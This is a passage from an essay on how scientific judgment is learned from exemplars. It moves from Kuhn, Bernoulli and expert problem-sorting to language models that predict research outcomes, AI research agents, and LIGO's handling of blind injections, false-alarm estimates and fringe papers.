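The same reasoning works at any other point in the swing, so the two pendulums swing in step throughout. For a uniform rod of length *L* hung from one end, the sum is *ML*²/3 and *d* is *L*/2, so ℓ is two-thirds of *L*. A metre-long rod therefore swings in step with a point pendulum about 67 centimetres long.

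Daniel Bernoulli then found a way to see water flowing from a hole in a tank as Huygens's pendulum. Suppose the hole is a depth *h* below the surface, and a small mass of water *m* leaves at speed *v*. Afterwards the tank looks the same except that a thin layer, also of mass *m*, is missing from the top. The effect is as if that layer had fallen to the hole, so the centre of gravity of all the water, of total mass *M*, has dropped by *mh*/*M*. Now let every particle climb separately with the speed it has, like the pieces of the rod. If the hole is small, the water in the tank hardly moves, and only the water in the jet climbs appreciably. It rises by *v*²/(2*g*), which raises the common centre of gravity by *mv*²/(2*gM*). Setting the rise equal to the drop gives

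*v* = √(2*gh*).

Water leaves a hole one metre below the surface at about 4.4 metres per second, the speed Galileo's ball would have after falling a metre. (Evangelista Torricelli had proposed this formula in the 1640s, so what people still needed was a good derivation.)

All three solutions use the same law, which physicists of the time stated as "Actual descent equals potential ascent." Kuhn thought these words were almost useless to someone who had not worked through the problems. In the tank, no water visibly falls from the surface to the hole, because water is already at the hole. A student has to learn to count the outflow as a descent of the top layer. Ryle's weak chess player had the same trouble applying his maxims.

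### Ducks, geese and swans

In *Second Thoughts on Paradigms*, Kuhn gives a simpler example of learning without rules. A boy called Johnny, who can already recognise birds, walks through a zoo with his father. His father points out a swan. Johnny then calls a goose a swan and a duck a goose, and his father corrects him each time. By the end of the afternoon he can name the birds as well as his father, although he may be unable to define a swan.

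Kuhn suggests that Johnny's brain now processes what he sees differently. At first, swans looked as different from one another as they did from geese. Now the length and curve of the neck stand out, and the birds form three clusters with empty space between them. Johnny has also learned that nature has no birds halfway between a swan and a goose.

Johnny's father could instead try to give him a rule by drawing a boundary around each cluster. If he draws the boundaries tightly, the next slightly unusual swan will fall outside them. If he draws them so widely that they meet, every imaginable bird gets a name, and Johnny loses the information that some of those birds don't exist. A compromise would work for a while, but his father might have to move the boundaries whenever Johnny saw another swan.

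Kuhn accepts that a philosopher could probably write rules to fit everything a group of scientists has done so far. But several sets of rules would fit, and they might lead to different conclusions about the next case. Ohm's law states that current equals voltage divided by resistance. One rule might define resistance as voltage divided by current, and another as the reading on a Wheatstone bridge, an instrument for measuring it. Suppose somebody applies a higher voltage than anyone has before, and the ratio of voltage to current changes. Under the first rule, Ohm's law can't fail, so the resistance must have changed. Under the second, the law fails at high voltages. Physicists would look for different explanations depending on which rule they had adopted, and before the experiment they may not have adopted either.

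### How experts and novices sort problems

The psychologists Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser tested which problems physicists see as similar in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981). They gave 24 textbook mechanics problems to eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had taken one mechanics course. Each person grouped the problems by how they would solve them, without actually solving them.

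The undergraduates and doctoral students sorted the physics problems into about the same number of piles but grouped them differently. The undergraduates sorted by the objects in the problem, with inclined planes in one pile and springs in another. The doctoral students sorted by physical principle, so they might put a spring problem with an inclined plane problem because both required conservation of energy. The doctoral students also took longer. In a follow-up where similar-looking problems required different principles, novices again tended to sort by appearance.

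These results fit Kuhn's claim that training changes which problems look alike. But the study was small and compared people at different stages of training instead of following the same people through it, so it doesn't show that doing problems caused the change. The results also complicate his view slightly, because the doctoral students could answer "Similar with respect to what?" by naming the principle. Kuhn could reply that the name doesn't explain how they saw that the principle applied, since the undergraduates had presumably heard of conservation of energy too.

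### Neural networks as a model of learned similarity

Kuhn didn't think this kind of knowledge was mysterious, and he was writing a computer program to imitate it. The program took each example as a string of numbers and transformed the numbers so that the distance between two results measured how similar the examples were. He thought the machine could design the transformations itself if someone labeled which examples belonged together, which is close to what happens in supervised learning.

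In 1989 the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed trained neural networks as a model of how scientists learn from exemplars. One of his examples was a network that other researchers had trained to tell the sonar echoes of undersea mines from those of rocks. After training, its internal activity for mines lay in a different region from its activity for rocks, although nobody had given it a rule for telling them apart. Such a network shows that a system can group things by similarity without using a list of criteria, which some of Kuhn's critics had doubted.

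But the researchers had described each echo as a set of numbers before giving it to the network. Bernoulli's achievement was to find a description of the tank that made it resemble a pendulum, and a network that starts with the right description doesn't have to do this. The objection applies less to language models, since nobody chooses a description especially for them, but they still mostly receive problems that somebody has put into words.

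A network can also learn the wrong similarity. The image classifier that recognised horses by a watermark made a mistake like that of the undergraduates who sorted problems by springs and slopes. An ordinary classifier also leaves no gaps between its categories, as Johnny's father would if he drew his boundaries too widely. Johnny might hesitate over a bird halfway between a goose and a swan, but such a classifier assigns every input to a category it knows. This may be why the Virgo network confidently gave familiar names to unfamiliar kinds of noise.

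After a great deal of earlier training, Gemini learned to sort astronomical images fairly well from instructions and fifteen examples. Johnny, too, had spent years looking at other things before his trip to the zoo. The common objection that a child needs only a few birds while a network needs thousands of pictures therefore seems weaker now.

### Whether practice on checkable problems is enough

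Training by prediction gives a model some practice at solving problems, because the model has to predict each line of a worked solution before seeing it. But it always continues from the textbook's previous line, which is normally correct. A student who mistakes the leaking tank for another kind of problem has to notice that her equations aren't leading to a solution, and a model learning to predict finished solutions gets little practice at that.

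Practice against a checker fills much of this gap, because the model has to work from its own attempts, including bad ones. For problems with answers in the back of the book, this seems close to what Kuhn had in mind. But an instructor may point out that one problem is like another, while a checker tests only the result. A model may reach the answer some other way, and models still sometimes fail on reworded versions of familiar puzzles. Kuhn's exemplars also included laboratory exercises with instruments such as the Wheatstone bridge. He thought students learn words and nature together, and a written problem supplies only the words.

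Textbook problems also differ from research because a student knows that each one has a solution and that it probably depends on the chapter she has just read. A researcher choosing a project has neither assurance. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, point out that it is hard to train a model with checkable answers for open-ended work such as judging research ideas. They and others have therefore looked for something in the scientific record to serve as the answer.

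### Predicting the results of experiments

Published results could serve as worked examples. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) describes a test called BrainBench. Neuroscientists took 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and changed the main result of each, for example by turning an increase into a decrease, but left the background and methods unchanged. The test-taker has to pick the original abstract over the altered one.

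The researchers measured each version's perplexity and counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice, rather than asking the model a question. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average training penalty per token, so it is lower for text the model predicts better. The models averaged 81.4 per cent, compared with 63.4 per cent for 171 neuroscientists. Counting only the human answers in the top fifth for self-reported expertise raised the human score to 66.2 per cent.

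Luo and colleagues looked for signs that the models had memorised the abstracts and found none. A small model they trained only on neuroscience papers, leaving out preprints and the test abstracts, also beat the experts. The models did much worse when given only the sentences containing the result, so they must have been using the background and methods as well. Further training on neuroscience papers raised one model's score by three percentage points, while versions tuned for conversation did worse than the originals.

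This is good evidence that the literature contains traces of what neuroscientists tend to find, and that a model can learn them by predicting text. It's weaker evidence that the models could forecast an experiment nobody has run. Scientists write their abstracts after they know the result and may choose the background to lead up to it, so a model could notice that an altered result doesn't fit the abstract's opening. The neuroscientists read the same text, but they may have been thinking about brains while the models relied on habits of writing. Models and experts also found different items difficult. The average correlation in item difficulty was only 0.15 between a model and the experts, compared with 0.75 between models.

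Later work makes it even less likely that the models reached their answers as people do. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text in reverse order, which no scientist could learn neuroscience from, also excelled at BrainBench. Models that work differently from people can still give right answers, but they may not fail where people do.

### Predicting which ideas and papers succeed

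Choosing what to work on requires comparing ideas before anyone has tested them. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tests whether a system can predict which of two AI research ideas will do better on a set of benchmarks. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas from conference papers, let it search for related papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs published after the original model's training data ended. It was right 77 per cent of the time, while o3, a more advanced OpenAI model without this training, did no better than guessing. On ideas about language processing, the trained system scored 64.4 per cent, well above human experts. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar method to much smaller models, using results from public leaderboards.

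Benchmark scores show whether an idea worked but not whether it was worth trying. Tong and colleagues used citations to judge whether ideas were worth trying. They made about 720,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. They trained a model to read both titles and abstracts, reason about them and choose a paper, rewarding it when it chose the one with more citations. They counted it as correct only if it chose the right paper when shown the pair in both orders, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. Training raised the score of a medium-sized open model from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent. It scored 83.1 per cent on papers from 2025, after the training period.

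OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 per cent on the first test without any special training. General training may therefore teach a model a good deal about which papers attract citations, although GPT-5.4 may also have read about some of these papers' later success. Tong and colleagues call the ability they measure scientific taste, by which they mean judging and proposing ideas with long-term impact, but the papers from 2025 had had little time to show such impact. Citations also depend on how fashionable a topic is and who wrote the paper.

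Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models to predict which of four journal tiers a recent article had been published in, across eight fields. The models were given only a short statement of the article's question and theory, with no methods, results or names. In management, the best model was right 59.2 per cent of the time. Journal editors and board members reached 41.6 per cent by majority vote, and leading general models averaged 31.1 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

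The editors had an unfamiliar task, because they normally judge a paper with its methods and results. Each statement also received only about three expert ratings, so the majority vote combined few opinions. But the model's advantage over the untrained models is harder to dismiss. Gong and colleagues describe editors' judgment as collective tacit knowledge, which no single editor can fully state. If they are right, their model learned part of this knowledge from about 4,500 examples, without taking part in editorial meetings.

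The model recovered a record of what editors chose, which may differ from what they should have chosen. A model trained on past decisions can learn a field's prejudices along with its standards. *Merit or networks?* (2026), which uses a similar model to study economics, calls the output a prediction from the text, not a measure of a paper's intrinsic merit.

General models seem to be much worse at some of these judgments than others. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) looks at a model's ratings of 276 papers in finance and accounting. Its ratings of correctness and clarity helped predict which papers reached one of the top three journals, but its ratings of originality and significance didn't. The link with correctness was only just statistically significant. Still, the pattern is plausible, since textbooks explain what makes an argument valid far more often than what makes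 a question worth asking.

One result gives some support to Kuhn's view that people see such similarities directly instead of working them out from criteria. Gong and colleagues found that their models did better when trained to predict the tier directly than when trained with reinforcement learning to reason about it first. But Tong and colleagues got good results with reasoning, so the advantage of direct prediction may depend on the task or the training method.

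### Agents on unpublished research questions

These studies asked models to choose between options that people had already written down. A researcher also has to make decisions in the middle of a project, when there may be no good option to choose. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the input data of a model that analyses tables has changed in character.

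They gave each paper's central question to an agent, a program that let Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 run code, search the web and delegate tasks. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed the agent's results as they would a conference submission, scoring the results for one paper 2 out of 6 and for the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

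The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments, running hundreds of experiments and writing code to reproduce their results. People stepped in only for matters such as a bug in the agent program, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and the authors said these ideas resembled their own early approaches.

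The agents dropped their most ambitious hypotheses after quick tests on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches in fourteen hours and then, with 110 hours left before its original deadline, argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the inference "a huge leap". A failed test counts against an idea only if the test was fair, and the agents didn't seem to recognise when their tests were too weak.

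The agents also misjudged criticism. They had AI reviewers comment on their drafts, and the reviewers caught many of the faults that the human experts found worst. But the reviewers also made many minor complaints, and the agents treated all the criticisms as about equally important. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they needed better data or a new approach. Neither agent started again, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Ryle might have said that they had only museum-possession of the standards for a good paper, since they could get a list of their drafts' faults but not use it to decide what to do next.

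Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a different agent program. This agent did find a real dataset in which the data had changed, but it spent most of its money before testing any idea on a large scale. It too produced a negative result without a new contribution. Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers, who had answered the same questions themselves, knew that an AI system had written the papers. Some of the researchers were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The agents had to submit a paper even if they found nothing, which may have encouraged the negative results. But the reviewers' complaints about the data and the reasoning were specific, and the AI reviewers made many of the same ones.

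Published papers may be poor examples for learning the judgment the agents lacked. A paper shows the approach that worked and usually leaves out how long the researchers persisted with it when it wasn't working, much as laser and sapphire papers left out the number of failed runs. A model can learn from papers what a finished study looks like, but little about when to give up on an idea. Kirgis and colleagues offer other explanations, including that models learn how long tasks take from people's writing, although models work much faster than people. They disagree among themselves about whether the underlying problem was a lack of creativity, poor judgment or getting stuck on an early idea.

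Kirgis and colleagues also suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could provide the check that research lacks, so that agents could practise research as they now practise mathematics. In their experiments, the agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. Testing whether the reviewer can tell good research from bad would require showing it the original authors' papers too.

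## Deciding when evidence is strong enough: gravitational-wave detection

To test whether an AI reviewer can tell good research from bad, someone has to know which is which. Scientists trying to detect something for the first time may not know for years. Physicists searched for gravitational waves for about half a century, and several times had to decide whether a jump in their data was strong enough to announce. Collins began interviewing them in 1972 and was still studying them when they made the first accepted detection in 2015. By then they had turned many, but not all, of the judgments he watched them argue about into written rules.

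### Weber's claims and the experimenter's regress

Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, built the first gravitational-wave detectors in the 1960s. Each was an aluminium cylinder weighing more than a tonne, which a passing wave should have set ringing faintly. Heat and traffic also shake a bar, so Weber put a second one near Chicago, about 1,000 kilometres away, and looked for moments when both jumped together. In 1969 he announced that this happened too often to be chance. Other physicists were surprised, because waves strong enough to shake his bars should have been extremely rare. By the mid-1970s several other groups had built bars and found nothing.

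Their failure didn't automatically refute Weber. The Western groups that couldn't match Moscow's sapphire measurements really were doing something wrong, and Weber's critics might have been too. Scientists normally check an instrument by seeing whether it gets the right result, but here they disagreed about whether strong waves were reaching the Earth, and so about whether a good detector should find any. Collins calls this circular problem the experimenter's regress. The laser builders never faced it, because a working laser could make the wall smoke. Without a test like that, Collins argued, experiments alone can't end a dispute, and scientists end it partly by social means such as deciding whom to trust.

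Allan Franklin, a historian and philosopher of physics, disagreed. According to the history of science blog Shells and Pebbles, he argued that ordinary checks fully justified the rejection of Weber's claims. The critics calibrated their bars carefully and analysed their data with more than one kind of algorithm, while Weber did neither and had errors in his computer programs. In his best-known error, Weber reported that his bar had detected a signal at the same time as one in Rochester, New York, but he had mixed up the time zones and was comparing recordings made four hours apart.

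Collins replied that the critics had calibrated their bars with small electrical pushes, which are a fair test only if a gravitational wave would affect a bar in the same way. He also objected that Franklin had relied on published papers. Weber seemed less isolated in Collins's interviews with the physicists than he does in print.

The four-hour mistake seems to avoid the regress, though. Even without knowing whether gravitational waves exist, physicists could see that something was wrong with an analysis that found matches between unrelated recordings. So Franklin seems right that they had good reasons. But they had no rule for how many such failures should be enough to reject a claim, and they probably didn't all give the same failures the same weight. Much like a model trained on text, Franklin could build a sound case against Weber from papers, but he couldn't find out from them what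 had persuaded each physicist.

### Evidential cultures

After Weber, physicists still disagreed about how cautious to be. In 1998 Collins compared a group at Frascati, near Rome, with American groups, and called their different habits "evidential cultures". The Frascati physicists thought a laboratory could publish a suggestive result and let the wider community find out whether it was right. The Americans thought a group should settle this internally and take joint responsibility for whatever it published.

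Groups also differ in how much they infer from data. A group can describe the same two jumps as a coincidence between instruments, as a sign of gravitational waves or as the collision of two black holes, and each claim is riskier than the one before. Collins's remaining dimension is how improbable a chance result must be before a group will publish. A group that reports only an unexplained coincidence can reasonably set a lower threshold, because it is claiming less.

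These habits leave traces in text. Particle physicists, for example, usually write of "evidence" for a particle when chance alone would produce a result that strong about once in 700 attempts (three standard deviations), and of "observation" when the figure is about one in 3.5 million (five standard deviations). A model could learn which words go with which numbers even if nobody stated the convention. But it would see few of the results that a cautious group decided not to publish, so it would have trouble learning how strong a result that group requires before publishing.

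### The Equinox event

By 2007 LIGO had three detectors, two at Hanford in Washington State and one at Livingston in Louisiana, but no real signal to practise on. LIGO's *Blind Injection*, a set of slides from that year, proposed that a small team secretly fake some signals to test both the searches and the collaboration's process for claiming a detection. As Shawhan (2007) explains in *Update on Blind Injections*, the team would push on a mirror at the end of one arm of each detector, timing the pushes to match the delay between sites that a real wave would have. It chose the number of fakes at random, with an average of about two, and expected about one while all three detectors were running. The chance of getting none during that time was therefore about *e*⁻¹, or 37 per cent, so the analysts couldn't assume there was a fake to find.

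A blind injection partly avoids the experimenter's regress because somebody knows the right answer. It still depends on the assumption that a real wave would look like the fake one, much as calibrating the bars depended on the assumption that a real wave would act like the electrical pushes.

On 22 September 2007, the detectors registered a short burst at around 100 hertz. In *Gravity's Ghost*, Collins (2011) says he watched the physicists argue about it for 18 months. The burst was hard to judge because they were searching for bursts of any shape, so they had no predicted signal to compare it with, and many ordinary glitches looked much the same.

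A year later, Blackburn (2008), in *Follow up of the Equinox Event*, asked a meeting in Amsterdam whether the collaboration could claim a detection. Noise would produce a low-frequency event this strong about once in 26 years, which meant a 2 per cent chance of one in the data the search had covered. If the analysts also discarded data from certain suspect periods, the figures became once in 43 years and 1 per cent. A preliminary analysis restricted to signals of almost exactly this type gave once in 300 years. The figures differ because each is based on a different set of false alarms. Someone who chooses the set after seeing the event can easily make it look rarer than it is.

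Blackburn also listed some unquantified considerations. Nobody had found an instrumental cause, the detectors agreed unusually well, and the event had passed a long checklist. But one of the Hanford detectors had been producing more weak glitches than usual around that time. The collaboration also ran several burst searches, so a 2 per cent chance in one of them wasn't very impressive. Blackburn concluded that the event was very interesting but "does not qualify as a gold-plated detection".

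In March 2009, at a meeting in Arcadia, California, the collaboration opened the injection team's envelope and learned that the Equinox event was a fake. GWOSC's public record, *S5 Burst Hardware Injections*, confirms this. The team had also faked a signal from two dense stars spiralling into each other. According to *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010), the search had picked up this signal in all three detectors, but a rule excluded it because the ground was shaking at Livingston. When people examined the data, the signal looked nothing like the false alarms that the shaking caused.

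The collaboration had declined to claim one injected signal and had discarded the other under its rules. The first decision may have been reasonable. Physicists who announced every event with a 2 per cent chance of being noise would eventually announce a false one, and they all knew what had happened to Weber. The second decision is harder to defend, because people who looked at the discarded signal noticed a difference that the rule didn't account for.

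### The Big Dog

On 16 September 2010 the detectors picked up a much stronger candidate, and this one had a predicted shape. Two black holes or neutron stars spiralling together circle faster and faster, so the frequency of their gravitational waves rises in a "chirp". According to LIGO's account, the scientists on duty recognised the chirp immediately. They asked astronomers to point telescopes at the part of the constellation Canis Major that the signal seemed to come from, and the event became known as the Big Dog.

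Nearly everyone was soon convinced that the signal was either real or a blind injection, according to *Gravitational Waves* (2012), a review of the field. They had to analyze it either way. In Nautilus' *The Cosmologists Who Faked It*, one of the analysts compares this to bidding on a $100 million painting that might be a forgery.

Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence*, describe how the collaboration ruled out other causes. Seismometers, microphones, magnetometers and radio receivers at the sites had recorded nothing that could explain the signal. But a loud glitch had occurred at Livingston nine seconds before the signal ended. Such glitches happened 10 to 30 times a day, so the chance of one falling in any particular nine seconds was only 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. The analysts still decided it was a coincidence. The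 signal had taken less than four seconds to sweep through the detector's range of frequencies, so it didn't overlap with the glitch, and reanalysing the data without the glitch gave no sign of a connection.

The members also had to agree on what to claim. Collins gives a chapter of *Gravity's Ghost and Big Dog* to the choice between "discovery" and "evidence", and another to "Twenty-Five Philosophical Decisions". The members called their draft paper "Evidence for the Direct Detection of Gravitational Waves from a Black Hole Binary Coalescence". An internal committee checked the work, and everyone voted to announce it. On 14 March 2011 some 300 people gathered in Arcadia, with another 100 on video, to open the envelope, and they learned that the Big Dog was also a fake.

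The draft also had some details wrong. The injection team had meant to imitate a neutron star and a black hole, not two black holes, and to place them in a different part of the sky. Within hours, people traced the differences to the team's software, which used an outdated model of the wave and had a sign error for one detector. The analysts had done a good job of interpreting the signal they received.

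### How to count false alarms

Abadie and colleagues estimated that noise would produce a signal like the Big Dog about once in 7,000 years, although the detectors had been running for little more than a year. They used a method called time slides, which developed from Weber's practice of comparing the recordings from his bars with a delay between them.

Suppose the analysts shift Livingston's recording by five seconds relative to Hanford's. A gravitational wave takes at most about 10 milliseconds to travel between the sites, so no wave can cause a match between the shifted recordings. The matches that remain show how often unrelated events line up by chance. The analysts count them, shift the recording by another five seconds and repeat. If each detector has a time *T* of usable data and each shift is *s*, all the possible shifts together provide a background time of about

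*T*_b = *T*²/*s*.

For the Big Dog this came to 200,000 years, which is what one would get from about 65 days of data at each site.

In those 200,000 years the analysts found five matches at least as strong as the Big Dog. All five combined the Big Dog's own signal at Hanford with a glitch at Livingston. The physicists called such combinations "little dogs" and argued about whether to count them. When the analysts left out eight seconds of data around the event, they found no match as strong. They also had to multiply the false-alarm rate by six, because they had searched three ranges of mass and two combinations of detectors, and noise could produce a false alarm in each search.

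| | Little dogs counted | Little dogs left out |
|---|---|---|
| Matches at least as strong in 200,000 years | 5 | 0 |
| False-alarm rate in one search | Once in 40,000 years | Less than once in 200,000 years |
| Rate after multiplying by six | Once in 7,000 years | Less than once in 33,000 years |

Abadie and colleagues used the higher rate, once in 7,000 years. If false alarms occur at a rate *F*, the chance of at least one in an observing time *t* is 1 − e^(−*Ft*). For 0.47 years of data, that chance is about 7 in 100,000.

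There is a good argument for leaving the little dogs out, but it assumes that the Big Dog was real, which is what the physicists were trying to find out. If it was real, its Hanford signal doesn't belong in an estimate of how often noise alone would produce such an event. But if it was noise, then Hanford sometimes produces very loud glitches, and this one could have lined up with something at Livingston at another moment.

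The estimate of once in 40,000 years is also less reliable than it looks, because all five matches depend on a single event at Hanford. Smaller shifts would produce more background time but not more data. *On the background estimation by time slides* (2009) showed that the estimate stops getting more precise after a certain number of shifts.

In *Systematic errors in estimation of gravitational-wave candidate significance* (2016), Capano, Dent and colleagues tested both options on simulated data. They generated 100,000 observing runs for each of 14 combinations of noise and signals. Because they had chosen the noise, they could calculate the exact probability that noise would produce an event as strong as the loudest one in each run. Three groups of analysts, who didn't know how the noise had been generated, then estimated this probability with and without the coincident events' data.

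Leaving the events' data out gave estimates that were correct on average but usually too low. For the rarest events, when real signals were absent or uncommon, the typical estimate was 10 to 100 times too low. For example, suppose the correct probability is 1 in 10,000. If nine estimates are zero and the tenth is 1 in 1,000, their average is right, but nine of the ten make the event look rarer than it is. With the events' data left in, the typical estimate was about right in most simulations, but the average was too high.

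Capano and colleagues recommended keeping the data in for a first detection. Their simulations showed what kind of error each method leads to, but not which error is worse. That depends on what is at stake, and after Weber a false first detection would have been very embarrassing.

### How much became written

The upgraded LIGO detectors recorded their first real signal, from two merging black holes, on 14 September 2015, when no blind injection was under way. The analysts shifted one detector's data relative to the other's in steps of a tenth of a second, which gave them about 600,000 years of background from 16 days of data. They divided that figure by three because they had searched for three classes of source. They estimated that noise would produce a signal this strong less than once in 203,000 years, a significance of more than five standard deviations.

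They included the event's own data in its background but left them out when judging weaker candidates, because an event they had accepted as real could no longer count as noise. *1-OGC* (2018), a catalogue compiled from LIGO's public data, states the same procedure in a few sentences. A reader, or a language model, can now learn from a paper how to handle little dogs without having heard the argument.

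Thresholds are in print too. The catalogue that the LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations released in 2025 (KAGRA is a detector in Japan) lists candidates with at least a 50 per cent probability of coming from a real source. In simplified form, this probability is

*p* = *S*/(*S* + *N*),

where *S* is the rate at which real signals of that kind and strength turn up in the search and *N* is the rate for noise. The collaborations give detailed measurements only for candidates that noise would imitate less than once a year. A merger with the Equinox event's false-alarm rate of once in 26 years would easily pass. Physicists can afford to be less strict because they now know that mergers are fairly common. So the threshold isn't a fixed fact about good evidence that a model could learn once from old papers. It changed when the physicists learned more about the sky.

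LIGO scientists also turned some of their experience with the instruments into rules. *Detection Confidence Tests for Burst and Inspiral Candidate Events* (Gouaty, 2008) describes an early version of LIGO's checklist, in which many tests were still "qualitative and based on the experience gained about the instruments". Gouaty expected his colleagues to make many of them quantitative. In one of his examples, a candidate appeared when the Livingston detector was so noisy that it could detect merging neutron stars only up to 2.5 megaparsecs away, instead of the usual 8.5 to 10.5. Control room staff had noted the noise in their log, and the collaboration later created an automatic flag for such periods.

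### What people still had to discuss

Applying such flags mechanically can lead to mistakes. In another of Gouaty's examples, a simulated signal coincided with ground shaking at Hanford that was stronger than at 99.7 per cent of about a thousand randomly chosen moments. A rule that rejected every candidate coinciding with such strong shaking would have rejected this one. The analysts kept it because the shaking had no visible effect on the detector's output.

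A real signal raised a similar problem in August 2017. Hanford recorded what looked like two merging neutron stars, but the automatic search reported no matching event at Livingston. A loud glitch there about a second before the merger had led the software to exclude the data. A satellite detected a burst of gamma rays less than two seconds after the merger. When people looked at a picture of the Livingston data, they could see the chirp running through the glitch. They removed the glitch and used the signal to help astronomers find the source. People still did this sort of inspection for the 2025 catalogue, which excludes candidates they vetoed after checking the surrounding data.

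An unusual event is harder to judge by formula. If physicists detected a burst from an unknown kind of source, they would have no established rate to use for *S*, and they might not know what shape to expect. They would again have to weigh considerations like those on Blackburn's list.

Even the 2015 event raised questions that time slides couldn't answer. A LIGO presentation on blind analysis (2017) notes that physicists rarely base a discovery on one event, and compares this one with a particle found at Brookhaven in 1964 and the 25 or so neutrinos from a supernova in 1987. It also considers whether an "evil genius" could have faked the signal, and says that LIGO's members couldn't work out how to do it themselves. Time slides can't test for forgery, because a good forger would make the signals in the two detectors match.

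*Shells and Pebbles* argues that physicists accepted the 2015 detection without controversy, which would be a problem for Collins's view that social factors decide what counts as a result. But in 2017 a group in Copenhagen used the public data to challenge LIGO's treatment of noise. As Quanta Magazine (2017) reports, the LIGO physicist Ian Harry replied that the group had missed some subtleties of the analysis and that he couldn't reproduce the correlations it claimed. The group found errors in his code, but he said they made no difference. Quanta Magazine's *New Studies Rescue Gravitational-Wave Signal From the Noise* describes two later papers by independent physicists who extracted the signal cleanly. So some outsiders working from published data and papers got the wrong answer, while others got the right one. They were able to settle the matter despite the experimenter's regress, probably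 because physicists by then largely agreed on how to analyse such data.

### Learning from papers and from arguments

A model trained on papers could probably learn most of the procedure, including how to shift the data, what to multiply by, when to leave out an event's own data and which threshold a catalogue uses. *Improving the Detection of Gravitational-Wave Signals in Real Time* (2025) explains step by step how one of the main search programs estimates significance. A model could also learn many of the arguments for these choices, since Capano and colleagues set out both sides of the dispute over the little dogs.

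Papers contain much less about how physicists combine considerations that have no common scale. Abadie and colleagues report that the glitch nine seconds before the Big Dog was unrelated, but not who doubted it or what changed their minds. Blackburn's slides on the Equinox event are more informative than the later papers because they record the arguments on both sides before anyone knew the answer. The slides are now public, and Collins has published much of what people said in meetings and emails, but most collaborations don't have a sociologist observing them.

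A developer with access to all the emails might still have trouble interpreting them. Collins relied heavily on emails for his account of the Big Dog, but at that time he knew nearly everyone who wrote them. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016), he looks at 104 emails that he saved from the first two days after the 2015 signal. They came from 45 people, and he knew only about 20 of them. He often couldn't tell how seriously to take an argument, because he didn't know who was making it or why. When he told one physicist that he found an argument very weird, the physicist agreed but said it was less weird considering who had made it.

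A model might do better than Collins here. The emails have names on them, and years of them would contain evidence of whose objections had turned out to be right and whose were ignored. The model would miss what people said over dinner, but it could read far more of the correspondence than any newcomer.

It would be harder to find out whether the model had learned good judgment or only the collaboration's habits. Physicists can add thousands of simulated signals to their data and train a network on them to tell signals from noise. But the collaboration argued at length about a blind injection only a few times. The envelopes opened in 2009 and 2011 revealed three fake signals in total, and a model would have read the answers in its training text.

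## Telling fringe science from mainstream science

LIGO's physicists have to dismiss most papers almost at once, though they could argue for 18 months about one burst in their data. One told Collins he had about 800 papers saved on his computer that he would read if he had time. Much of what they skip is good work outside their specialty. They also skip fringe science, which the specialist community does not take seriously even though it has the form of science and is often by trained scientists. Fringe papers can look like any others to an outsider. A model trained on text may learn from both fringe and mainstream papers, so its answers depend partly on whether the text shows which are which.

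### A paper that ten specialists would not study

Late in 2010 a physicist sent Collins a paper arguing that LIGO could never detect gravitational waves. LIGO's light travels through a vacuum, and according to the paper a wave would have an effect only if the light travelled through a dielectric, an insulating material such as glass. The author, whom Collins calls John Clapham, worked in the physics department of an established university. His paper had appeared in the journal *Progress in Physics*, and a physicist in the field called the paper "professionally done".

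In *Rejecting Knowledge Claims* (published in a journal as *Rejecting knowledge claims inside and outside science*, 2014), Collins describes emailing the paper to a dozen gravitational-wave specialists and asking what they would do if a colleague had sent it to them. Ten replied, half of them very senior. None would study it further, and only two would ask anyone else's opinion. None had heard of the paper, two had heard of its journal, and one had heard of Clapham.

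The two who knew the journal regarded it as a place for papers that couldn't pass ordinary peer review. Four people complained about the citations, which were mostly to Clapham's own work and to a few obscure journals. One called it a paper from "planet [Clapham], only lightly coupled to the rest of reality". Several thought attacks on relativity were out of date. They said that Clapham ignored many experiments showing that light travels at the same speed in every direction, and that other experiments would have detected his effect by now. One senior theorist had ignored all such papers since the mid-1990s. Collins considers this patient, because most physicists had stopped reading them decades earlier.

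Only one respondent said he could reject the paper on purely technical grounds. He had once calculated how gravitational waves affect an interferometer, and his results disagreed with Clapham's. Collins points out that the respondent's calculations rested on premises Clapham was disputing.

LIGO detected gravitational waves in 2015 with its light still travelling through a vacuum, which suggests that the specialists were right. But the survey is better evidence of how they reject papers than of how accurately they judge them. Collins chose a paper he expected them to reject, and he didn't send them an ordinary one for comparison. A physicist with 800 papers waiting might well have declined to study an ordinary paper too.

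### Which of their reasons could be rules

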